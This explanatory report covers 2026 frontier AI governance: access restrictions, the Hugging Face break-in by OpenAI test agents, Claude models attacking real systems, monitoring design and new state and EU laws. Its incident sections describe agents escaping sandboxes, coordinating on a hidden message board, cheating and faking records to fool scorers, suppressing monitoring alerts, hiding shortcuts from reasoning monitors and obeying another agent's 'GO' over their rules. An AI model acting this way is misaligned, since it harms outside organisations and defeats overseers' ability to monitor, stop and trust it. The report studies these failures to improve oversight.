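| Internal use only | Staff and the company's own agents | Almost everything, including shutting the model down | Damage to outside systems, or a stolen copy |
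| Selected partners | Named organisations under contract | Safeguards, permissions and who remains a partner | What partners have already learned |
| Verified users | People who pass a check of identity or purpose | Individual accounts, the checks and the safeguards | Misuse by someone who passed the check dishonestly |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Safeguards for everybody at once, or the service itself | Outputs that users have copied, including to train other models |
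| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Only future versions and advice | Every copy already downloaded |

Withdrawing a public service is technically easy but can disrupt customers who have built products on it. Widening access is usually much easier than narrowing it, so when the evidence is uncertain it makes sense to start with limited access. A developer can set these limits separately for each ability. In September, anyone could use Astra for ordinary work, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

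Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some agencies and businesses from legitimate work on their own defences. A hospital could fail to find a flaw in time because of the safeguard, and nobody would count that as an AI incident.

### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic faced this choice before OpenAI did. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws at a pace that alarmed national security officials, according to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026). Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

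The argument for this is that it gives companies that maintain widely used software a few months to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

But the restriction also let a private company decide who could defend themselves first. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. After the announcement, Jordamøn writes, several federal agencies wanted access to the model. Small firms outside the programme had to hope that a partner would find the flaws in the software they used.

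The results so far are mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Even if maintainers had made all 217 fixes in a single month, the rest would take almost two more years at that rate.

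The count is an imperfect measure of success, because the ledger may lag behind actual repairs and gives a minor bug the same weight as one that could take down a power station. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that the head start led to fixes for most of the bugs the AI found.

They are much weaker evidence against restricting access. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, the same maintainers would have had the same backlog, and attackers would have had the tool as well. Too few people can check a report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. A developer that plans a restricted release should therefore spend money on repairs as well as discovery. It should also decide in advance what progress would be enough to widen access.

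The head start was limited, since OpenAI released Astra about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Restricted access has since become an ordinary product tier, with Mythos offered alongside the more heavily safeguarded Fable.

### When the finding itself is dangerous

In a second, harder case from December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. This account comes from The New York Times, as summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

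In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they didn't announce a pause.

With Mythos, the main thing to control was the model. Here the companies must also control knowledge of a cryptographic attack, which might fit in a few pages and can't be taken back once someone has read it. Repairs can be slow because the same cryptographic method may be built into millions of devices from different manufacturers. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public until replacements are ready. But the people who design and install the replacements need to know what is wrong, so complete secrecy would leave the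 weakness in place.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of weaknesses found with AI but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If two American companies found these weaknesses, others may soon do so too, and a pause would then mostly delay the defence.

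Leaving the decision to the agency would create another problem, because the agency breaks foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and so may sometimes prefer that a weakness remain unrepaired. It would be better to include some people in the decision whose only job is defence, such as the experts who maintain the affected standards, and to set a date for reconsidering the secrecy.

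### Internal doesn't mean safe

Keeping a dangerous model in-house apparently doesn't reassure many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think engineers can fix this, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

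OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's point about internal models is more important, because a company can delay every launch and still run a dangerous model internally.

The Hugging Face break-in came from agents in internal training and evaluations, not from a public product, according to a UN-mandated panel's account summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues. From May to July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service they were using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit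 in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

Internal models can be more dangerous than public ones. Staff often use them with fewer restrictions. The models may have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of the next model, so a misaligned model could tamper with its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. Their weights are worth stealing even if the company never sells access. Far fewer outsiders can notice odd behavior.

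The frameworks cover internal use unevenly. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions deal with the risk from its own staff. It also reviews "high-risk" internal uses of models that might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than the models it has already covered. That rule is useful, but Anthropic can use the model for a month before telling the public. OpenAI now tests a model's alignment before internal use and can block that use, and it trains frontier models without live internet access.

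When a company uses a model only internally, it knows who the users are and can switch the model off without breaking thousands of customers' products. But these advantages help only if someone notices a problem and is willing to lose the work the model is doing.

### Approval by the government

After the Mythos announcement, the White House considered making evaluation mandatory before release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Advanced models would reach the public only after passing safety tests, as Jordamøn reported. This was a big change for an administration that had tried to block state AI laws.

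The best argument for approval is that it takes the final decision away from a company that profits from releasing the model. It would also hold competitors to the same standard, so a careful developer wouldn't lose customers to a careless one. Anthropic itself thinks the industry would probably be best governed by third parties who decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The case is especially strong for open weights, because nobody can reverse their release.

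The comparison with medicines has problems, though. A regulator approves a drug for a particular condition, after trials on patients who have it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and customers will use it for things that no trial covered. Models also change much faster than drugs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so a three-month review of the first would still have been running when the second came out. Regulators could reduce this problem by approving a family of models and requiring a new review only after a large change in ability.

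Two objections are more serious. Approval by an office as small as the American testing centre would mainly give companies an official endorsement, and officials with the power to license models could more easily delay one for political reasons.

Approval before release would also come too late for some of the worst risks. If the government had required it in July, the Hugging Face break-in would still have happened, because the agents were never considered for release. A rule meant to prevent such incidents would have to apply during training and internal use.

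The proposal hasn't become a requirement. Testing is still officially voluntary, and the White House Accord leaves the companies to police themselves. A narrower version would be easier to defend. It would require review of the few models with the most dangerous abilities, beginning before internal use, and would require formal approval only for publishing their weights.

### Holding back together

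Without a common rule, each company has to worry about what the others will do. In an invented example, two companies can each race or pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, 1 rather than 0 if it races), so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

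If the companies fear an accident enough that racing against a paused rival is worth only 2, each does best to pause when its rival pauses, but still does best to race when its rival races. Each therefore mainly needs to be sure that the other will pause. Anthropic's conditional promises make sense in this case, but they depend on good evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough.

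In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis supported the direction. They also cite an estimate that Anthropic had entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, which makes a long pause very expensive. Amodei added that competition with China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down.

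"We can't slow down alone" is also a convenient belief for a company. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for anyone else, and was still among the leaders when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. So a company can delay briefly without falling behind. The argument against slowing down alone is much stronger for a pause of a year or one with no end date.

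A joint pause could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. A court could take a similar view of an agreement among AI companies to delay their best models, because customers would wait longer and have less choice.

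On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs will need more evidence than similar statements, since competitors can reach the same opinion independently. But even a weak suit may make company lawyers nervous about future safety meetings.

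Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, but Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. Whether a waiver is needed probably depends on the subject, because agreeing on a release date or a limit on training restricts competition between companies, while sharing a method for detecting break-ins does not. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

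Antitrust guidance could make clear which technical exchanges between companies are legally safe, and it would be less likely than a safety exemption to become cover for keeping prices high or newcomers out. It probably couldn't protect an agreement to stop training. For that, the companies would need an exemption from Congress. Congress could also require the pause itself, and then the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

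## How can a model be watched and stopped once it is in use?

Tests before release miss some problems, and a model's users, tools and instructions keep changing afterwards. Someone therefore has to watch what the model does and be able to stop it. This also applies inside the company that developed the model, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### An agent that pays invoices

If a company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers, the first protection is to limit what the agent can access. Its account might let it read invoices and pay up to $2,000 to suppliers on an approved list, but not add a supplier or raise its own limit. The company should build these limits into its payment system as well as the agent's instructions, because a model can ignore or misread an instruction.

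The company also keeps a log of every payment, the invoice behind it and the model's written reasoning, and stores the log where the agent can't change it. A monitor, which may be a set of fixed rules or a second model, checks the log for warning signs, such as a familiar supplier with a new bank account. It can hold a suspicious payment until someone approves it, or let the payment through and flag it. Holding payments prevents more harm but delays some legitimate ones.

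Employees then review the flags. If they find a real problem, they need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation, so a message asking it to stop isn't enough. The company should be able to cancel the agent's credentials and shut down its processes and any other agents it has started. Afterwards, an incident report explains what went wrong to the people who can change the limits, the monitor or the model's training.

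### A hundred flags a day, or ten thousand

Human review gets harder as agents do more. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 1 is harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day, the number of flags is:

0.9 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100.9

Only 0.9 of these alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. The monitor's error rates seem good, but harmful actions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

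Reviewing these flags at five minutes each would take one person a full working day. Someone who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with checking the tasks the company uses to train models. Automatic monitors flagged flawed tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

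At a million actions a day and the same rates, the reviewers would get about 10,000 flags, of which 90 would be correct. The company would need about 105 full-time reviewers, and the monitor would still miss 10 harmful actions a day.

A second monitor could check the first one's flags. If it forwarded 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, people would see about 580 flags a day, of which 81, or about 1 in 7, would be real. Six or seven reviewers could handle that. But the two monitors together would miss 19 harmful actions a day, compared with 10 for the first alone. If both monitors used the same underlying model, the second would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes and remove fewer false alarms.

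Reviewing an agent's whole run also helps. If an agent takes five harmful steps, a monitor that misses one such step in ten would miss all five only once in 100,000 cases, provided its errors were independent. They may not be, because an agent that has found a harmful action the monitor doesn't recognise may repeat it. Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards can't undo it, so the monitor has to hold such actions until it has reviewed them.

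### Two months of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant to stop the agents from reaching the internet or communicating with one another. But they shared an internal service for installing software packages, and flaws in that service meant they could get around both restrictions.

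The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it.

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes follow, and they grow into a message board.
- Late May: An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
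- 27 June: A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop.
- 4–7 July: Heavy agent traffic knocks out the service. Staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuild it, which also wipes the board, and the tests resume.
- 8 July: Agents build a new board.
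- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16–17 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in. OpenAI gets in touch the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.
- 19–20 July: An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents, and a day later they make the connection to Hugging Face.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were looking for information about how ExploitGym scored their work. They had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would check how they got those answers. The agents attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI's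 version of ExploitGym didn't have.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing. It found at most six, and none of them alerted anyone.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff got an alert on 27 June, found the message board and let the run continue. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. People had noticed most of the important signs, but no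 rule required them to stop the run or tell someone who would.

The response on 19 July was slow too. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and cut back their internet access. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who must be told about a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

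The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes, because the run now pauses instead of continuing when staff are unsure. But it can only work for alerts that are rarely wrong. A company that paused for each of 100 false alarms a day would get little done, and its staff would soon learn to mark alerts as false without checking them.

METR's investigation was also short of human attention. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it misled the investigators. The agreed questions also didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. METR's account is therefore much better evidence of the investigated agents' behavior than of how well OpenAI managed them.

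### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety.

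OpenAI's own timeline gives some support to the first claim, because its staff had seen warnings since May. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen an attack of this size on another company. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

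The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Its most important request for oversight is a court order requiring monitoring and secure testing environments.

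IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports an allegation that on 20 September, after OpenAI's reforms, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. The state says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts, so OpenAI may not have broken it. If it didn't, the rule is too narrow, because the July incident also began with a sandbox escape.

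### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found in its records. In all of them, Claude models were attempting hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. According to Anthropic's instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected.

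In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In all four runs, the model's reasoning eventually included the conclusion that the company's systems were real, and the model carried on.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, its reasoning included a statement that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

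The third model, an unreleased research version, broke into a company's application but stopped by itself once it identified the target as real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April and Anthropic found them in late July, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

### Bad test environments or bad habits?

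These incidents may have happened because the companies configured their tests badly. Or the models may have learned to pursue a goal by means that nobody intended, and the bad configuration only gave them the chance. On 30 July, Anthropic said its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. A month later it blamed both. It thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task and had been willing to do harm to achieve a narrow goal.

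The first reading explains a lot. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and at least some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products.

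But a badly built test doesn't explain why so many agents continued after writing that the attack was out of bounds. METR quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The three Claude models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, although Anthropic warns that these comparisons weren't controlled.

The two readings may describe parts of the same process. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that made cheating possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. The same model before that training did not behave as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. So flawed training tasks can teach a model to cheat, and a flawed test can then give it the opportunity. OpenAI's records fit this account, since agents probed forbidden parts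 of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. However, Anthropic's experiment used an unusually high concentration of flawed tasks, and Anthropic doesn't think that cheating in training is the only cause.

If configuration is the problem, companies should confirm before every test that the sandbox is closed, and require outside testing firms to do the same. Anthropic now also asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

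If the problem is what models have learned, companies need to change the training. OpenAI is building training tasks that reward a model for saying that a task is broken or for stopping safely. It also wants models to distrust instructions from unverified agents. During the July attack, one agent paused after writing that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

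Several remedies make sense under either explanation. One is to remove impossible tasks, which prompt bad behavior during tests and teach it during training. In April, before any of this came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as flawed. Live monitors and a reliable way to stop a run also help.

A company can therefore start on these without settling the argument. It still matters who is right, because fixing the sandbox solves most of the first problem, but a model's bad tendencies remain when it runs in customers' systems.

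### Watching without teaching it to hide

The agents' written reasoning was some of the best evidence in the July incident. Agents went to great lengths to fake the records of their actions to fool the scorer, but METR found that they did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked results, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but both give good reason to record an agent's actions from outside the machine it is working on.

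A model's written reasoning can reveal that it plans to cheat, but training the model not to write such things can lead it to cheat without saying so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

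A model can avoid the penalty for mentioning a shortcut by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A monitor that relied entirely on written reasoning would have gone from missing about one shortcut in nine to missing more than one in three. It would also have raised fewer flags, so the model would have appeared to be improving.

Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, though this spring it found that it had done so by mistake in a fraction of its runs. A developer that sees cheating in the reasoning can still fix the task that rewarded it. The developer can also penalise the cheating, as long as it detects the cheating from the model's actions.

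Another approach is to read a model's internal activity. Anthropic has tools that translate some of this activity into text, and monitors based on them already run in its products. These monitors might catch a plan that the model never writes down. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are better used as an extra way to flag possible problems than as a reason to relax other controls.

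A monitor also has to be out of the agents' reach. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents can do this, a day without alerts might mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor wasn't working. A company can tell the difference by regularly running harmless test actions that should trigger an alert and checking that they do.

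### Fail the task first

Microsoft has proposed a rule for the situation that OpenAI's agents faced. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

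To check the shutdown rule, testers could order agents to stop at random points in long tasks, especially just before the tasks are finished. They would need to confirm that everything had stopped, including background processes and other agents. They should also check what the agent did before the order, because it could have saved a copy of its work and left instructions for another agent to continue, then complied.

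Even a perfect record would only show that the model accepts shutdown when asked. The company still needs to be able to cut off a model that refuses, and should test this separately by stopping agents without warning.

To test the second rule, testers could give an agent impossible tasks and leave a forbidden way to complete them within reach, much as Vaid did with faulty programming tests. The forbidden route should lead only to a simulated target inside a sealed environment. The agent passes if it stops and explains why. Testers should also include hard but solvable tasks, because a model could otherwise pass by giving up whenever a task is difficult, which customers wouldn't tolerate for long.

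Even after several thousand such tests without a violation, some agents could still break the rules. As in the earlier password example, 3,000 independent trials without a violation are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.1%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. At a 0.1% rate, about 20 out of 20,000 agents would break the rules, and a single agent started the message board that hundreds later used to coordinate the attack. Testers should therefore also include planted rule-breakers, as Vaid did.

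The rule also needs to specify who can grant an exception. The agent that accepted "GO" from a stranger could have claimed that it had permission. An auditor could check such a claim fairly easily if every permission had to come through a channel that other agents can't write to. It is much harder to check whether a model follows the rule when it doesn't suspect a test, so the auditor would also need logs from ordinary use.

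### What an incident report is for

An incident report should help people prevent the next incident, including people at other companies. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's first public account and found all three of its cases within another day. It later built some of its simulations using details OpenAI had published. A private report to an authority might not have had the same effect unless the authority had quickly passed on a warning.

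The Decoder reports that METR has listed the questions an investigation should answer. Some concern basic facts, such as which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. Others concern the agents' behaviour, including how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The rest are about causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it.

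The July incident suggests that a report should also say who saw the first sign, whom they told, who could have stopped the run and why they didn't. It should give the times of the first harmful action, the first alert and the stop, because the gaps between them show whether the monitor or the response was too slow. OpenAI has published most of these times but hasn't fully explained why staff let the run continue on 27 June, and says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

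METR acknowledges that a full investigation can take weeks or months. That is too long to wait if other companies use the same software or train on similar tasks. A company would do better to report the basic facts within days and the causes later, marking anything still uncertain. Some laws now set deadlines for first reports.

Near misses belong in these reports too. On 27 June no outside company had suffered serious harm, so a rule that covered only actual damage would have missed the best chance to prevent the July attack. But if companies report every odd action by an agent, officials will have too many flags to handle, like the reviewers in the earlier example. A reasonable rule would cover any escape from a sandbox, unauthorised access to someone else's system or interference with monitoring, even if no damage resulted.

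Without a shared definition of losing control, incident counts are hard to interpret. According to IBTimes UK, California says OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. These cases were not necessarily all successful attacks. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held back serious cases or used a stricter definition for its public count.

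Much of what the public knows about the July attack comes from OpenAI itself, so the lawsuit may also make other companies more reluctant to be open. METR acknowledged a similar concern: while editing its account, it considered that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. One compromise is to prevent prompt reports of near misses from being used to impose penalties, without protecting companies that cause harm or conceal it. Staff who find something like the June message board would then have a good reason to report it before an attack like the one in July.

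## What do governments now require?

A large AI developer that operates in California or sells to Europeans must now write down how it manages severe risks, follow those procedures, and report certain accidents to officials. New York and Illinois add similar duties from January 2027. None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. No US federal statute imposes comparable duties.

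### What California dropped

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a much milder bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 does not require a "kill switch" or a fixed testing regime, and that it allows 15 days for most reports. SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to $50 million if that computing cost $500 million.

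The final version of SB 53 also dropped mandatory outside audits and only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and an early version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, a delay meant to give what a California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow.

SB 53 narrowed SB 1047's definition of a safety incident, a change that got less attention but has mattered most since then. SB 1047 counted it as an incident if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 in most cases counts an incident only if someone is hurt.

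### Three states, one template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer decides the framework's content almost entirely, but breaking a published commitment is a violation, and the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

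A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments at each release. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it sets. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

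SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage these risks when they report a serious danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main differences are that New York allows 72 hours for incident reports, lets a state agency write further rules, and has no whistleblower protections. The agency is the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Fees from the developers will fund its new AI office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into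 Law*.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Most of its act takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The audits are new for an American state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, the auditor must see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid based on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

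| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Incident reports go to** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
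| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| **If lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes | No, but outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
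| **Main enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, disclose their owners and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

In all three states, frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for not reporting them.

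### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its provider from these extra duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

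Article 55 is short, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that fills in the details. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed. A signatory to the safety chapter agrees to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

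Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It usually begins by requesting information, and it can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and demand access through an interface or to the source code. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that in May European officials still depended on companies to volunteer access, and that only Britain's institute had tested Mythos directly. The new power should help if the AI Office has people who can do the testing.

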